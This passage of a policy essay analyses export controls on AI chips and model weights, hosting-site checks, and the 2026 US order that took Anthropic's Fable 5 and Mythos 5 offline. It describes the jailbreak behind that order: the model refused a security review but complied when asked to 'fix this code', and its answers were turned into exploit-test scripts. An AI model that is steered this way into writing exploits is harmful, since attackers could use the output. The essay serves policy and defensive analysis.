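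The exporter has to find out who the data centre's customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects the exporter to keep records of the centre's checks on its customers, including whether people from the restricted countries own or control them. If the centre won't provide this information, the law presumes the exporter knows about a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers a customer that rents chips to train or provide models for a restricted company. Data centres that already serve such companies on a large scale have 90 days to get a licence.

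A restricted company that rented enough chips in one place to train a new frontier model quickly would exceed the threshold. If each chip did roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's duties begin, and about a year to reach 10²⁵, the figure in the EU's AI Act.

The same threshold is far too high to catch someone making a published model more dangerous. Researchers needed only two chips for about 17 hours to attack the *Deep Ignorance* models. Even an attacker with $1 million of computing, as OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, could rent 750 chips at $3 an hour each for about 18 days without exceeding the threshold. The check also doesn't cover what a model can do, so someone from an unrestricted country could rent any number of chips to train a model for making weapons.

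A restricted company could also divide its work among data centres. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one, so it would probably catch a training run spread over several sites. But copies of a finished model can run independently, so a company could rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected data centres and run thousands of copies without exceeding the threshold at any of them.

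The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer received no hardware, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November. If a court decides that BIS needed the authority in that bill, it could strike down part of the November rule.

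### Weights as an export

US rules also briefly listed model weights as a controlled export, under the AI Diffusion Rule that the Biden administration released in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Sending them abroad would have required a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have refused by default except for a group of favoured countries. BIS thought no existing model met the threshold, but expected some to do so soon.

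Under the rule, BIS also claimed authority over foreign models trained on chips under US control. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) points out that a Chinese company would therefore have needed a US licence to give its own model to another company in China. BIS would have had difficulty even finding out about such a transfer.

Published weights were exempt, since there is little point in licensing a file that anyone can download. Closed models trained with less computing power than the largest published model were also exempt. But a developer could escape the rule by publishing its weights, and each release of a larger open model would have made more closed models exempt.

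BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it, including the control on model weights, in November 2026. With a licence requirement for weights, officials could detect a sale to a foreign company from the contract and payment. A theft would leave no such records, and the thief may need only a few hours to copy the files.

### Hosting sites

Many people get open-weight models from hosting sites such as Hugging Face. A government could require these sites to reject powerful models whose developers have not shown minimal risk. The sites receive the files before the public does, so they could stop a model before anyone downloads it. They could also compare later uploads with models they had already rejected.

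Hosting sites have restricted models before. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a text generator trained on posts from a message board known for offensive content. But a site can control only its own copies. In 2023, someone put the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on a file-sharing network about a week after Meta had offered them to approved researchers. A foreign site could also carry a model that American sites had rejected.

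If a site received 1,000 models a day and a proper check took one expert a full day, the site would need 1,000 experts to check them all. It could check only the largest files, since few groups publish models of that size, but it would then miss small models trained for one dangerous task. Requiring such checks would mainly stop casual users and law-abiding companies, because a determined attacker needs to find only one copy.

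### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government used export law against hosted models. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever located. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason.

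The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that night because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

The government's reason became public bit by bit. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

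The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive met White House officials shortly before they decided to restrict access. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm or deny that the chief executive had raised concerns. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler also said the order had not gone through a review by several agencies and did not need one.

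Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models for narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

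Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's paper after Anthropic shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but followed the instruction to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

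A script that tests a repair often has to trigger the flaw, so it can also show an attacker how to exploit it. This may explain why Moussouris considered the work ordinary defense while Sacks considered it a weapon. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only finding flaws, but on 30 June it acknowledged that Fable 5 had written one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic found in its own tests that eight other models, including the older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

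More than 100 security experts joined the public objections. SC Media reports that an open letter led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, described models of this class as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Most of these experts had not seen Amazon's paper. Moussouris, who served on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, had seen it, and her account supports Anthropic's claim that the bypass added little risk. Neither she nor Anthropic could rule out that the government had other evidence.

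On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask for that evidence. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### Back in stages

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved US institutions, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the controls still applied to every organisation the government had not approved.

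Commerce was also concerned about "diversion", in which a model reaches people other than its approved users. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Export law is better suited to this concern than to the jailbreak, because a list of approved partners can keep out a company with links to a rival government. Barring foreigners is a poor way to contain a jailbreak, since it works just as well for an American criminal.

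On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

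Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but wrongly blocked ordinary coding requests more often. Moussouris had predicted this trade-off, since people need the same ability to repair code. Anthropic and its partners began work on a common scale for jailbreaks, which they proposed would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's method would probably score low for added ability but higher for ease of discovery, because any programmer might type "fix this code".

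The order also put pressure on other companies. Kessler said they now knew that BIS could limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary review in the president's June order. The R Street Institute objected that this amounted to the compulsory approval that the June order had disclaimed, with less process. The government could justify acting quickly against a serious danger, but it is harder to justify leaving other developers to guess which test results would bring the same letter.

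### When a reply counts as an export

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the technology has to be released to that person, and a customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer without ever seeing the weights.

Commerce could reply that people can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. The essay compares this with recovering a program's source code from the version a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes do that, but the law does not treat giving the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's replies more strictly.

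Rozenshtein considers whether the government might control a model's weights, particular answers, or all access to the model. Weights fit most easily into export law, but customers of a hosted model never receive them. Particular answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for a cyberattack. Controlling all access is the hardest to justify, because most of Fable 5's users were asking about subjects other than cyberattacks. He thinks the legal theory is plausible but the facts are unclear.

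A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it. If Congress wants officials to have this power, it could settle the question by passing a law that covers remote access to models and states what evidence officials need. The Remote Access Security Act might not be enough, because it covers only remote use of technology already under export control.

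### Sorting users by nationality

A developer that hosts a model can see a user's email address, payment details and apparent location, but none of these establishes nationality. A foreign student may live in Boston, an American may work in Paris, and anyone can disguise their location by using a virtual private network (VPN) to route their connection through another country.

Even a passport would not always show whether a user was a foreign person under the order, which exempted lawful permanent residents of the United States. A French citizen with permanent residence could use the model, but a French colleague on a temporary work visa could not. Anthropic would therefore have had to check immigration papers as well. At a million people a day, checking 200 million users would take more than six months.

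Anthropic already checks photo ID when people apply for vetted access, so it could enforce a nationality rule for a few thousand users. It would still have to trust those users because, as the R Street Institute notes, an approved American could type a foreigner's question and forward the answer. A bank may also give thousands of employees in many countries access through a single account, which would make the rule harder to enforce.

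The partial restoration avoided most of these problems. Officials approved organisations by name and allowed their foreign employees to use the model, so nobody had to sort staff by nationality. That is much easier to enforce, but the government has to trust each organisation to control who uses its accounts. Members of the public, small companies and foreign allies also had to wait for access.

The shutdown showed how quickly a government can stop access to a model that a domestic company hosts. Anthropic disabled both models within hours, which would have protected people from a serious universal jailbreak. But it acted that quickly by blocking everyone, including people who were using the models to repair software.

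### Models from other countries

A shutdown at one company also leaves other countries' models available. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. Moussouris wrote in July that Chinese companies had been improving their models partly by distilling American ones. She thought that losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inconvenienced those companies but did not slow them down. The think tank CEPA adds that the order hurt defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

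The United States could bar American companies from hosting or using Chinese models. Officials could find violations at large companies through purchase records, audits and public websites. The ban would help if a model sent data back to its developer or contained hidden instructions. It would barely affect misuse, because a criminal could still download the weights from a foreign site and run them in private. American researchers who obeyed the ban could no longer study the model their attackers were using.

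Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States can regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. Domestic rules would prevent some harm, since American companies develop many of the most capable models. But China's government is best placed to impose rules on a Chinese developer before it publishes a model.

### What an agreement could cover

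Countries that can't regulate each other's developers could agree to apply the same rules to their own. Toh and Jain's proposed standards body could write those rules. Miotti's single institution for the most powerful systems would go further. Anthropic hopes its work with the US government can be the start of a template for global coordination. Other governments would then have to trust a process whose terms they could not read in the Fable case.

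The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate export controls, shows the risk of wording a control too broadly. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to their list. Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that renegotiated the text, says the wording was so broad that it accidentally covered people who reported software flaws or responded to attacks. Winning exemptions for them took years. China is not a member, so even a well-drafted Wassenaar rule on AI models would leave out the main source of strong open-weight models.

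An agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. Inspectors could look for the largest training runs, because a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would draw more than 100 megawatts and be hard to hide. They could also compare a country's chip purchases with the chips they found on site. But a group of 750 chips would draw only about one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary building. Inspectors also couldn't easily tell from power use whether a large data centre was training a new model or answering customers' questions.

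Publishing a model is much easier to detect than training one. Any government can download published weights and test them, so governments could fairly easily check a promise not to publish models above an agreed level of danger, though only after the release. They would have to agree on the tests beforehand, or they could dispute each other's results. They would also have to decide what happens after a violation.

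Biology may be the easiest subject for a first agreement. A pandemic started with the help of a published model would spread across borders, so China has its own reason to stop a Chinese company from publishing such a model. Agreement on hacking would be harder, because intelligence agencies in the United States and China may want models that can break into networks. The first agreement might need only a few signatories, since few countries have developers near the frontier. But as training gets cheaper, groups in countries that never signed could also afford to build dangerous models.
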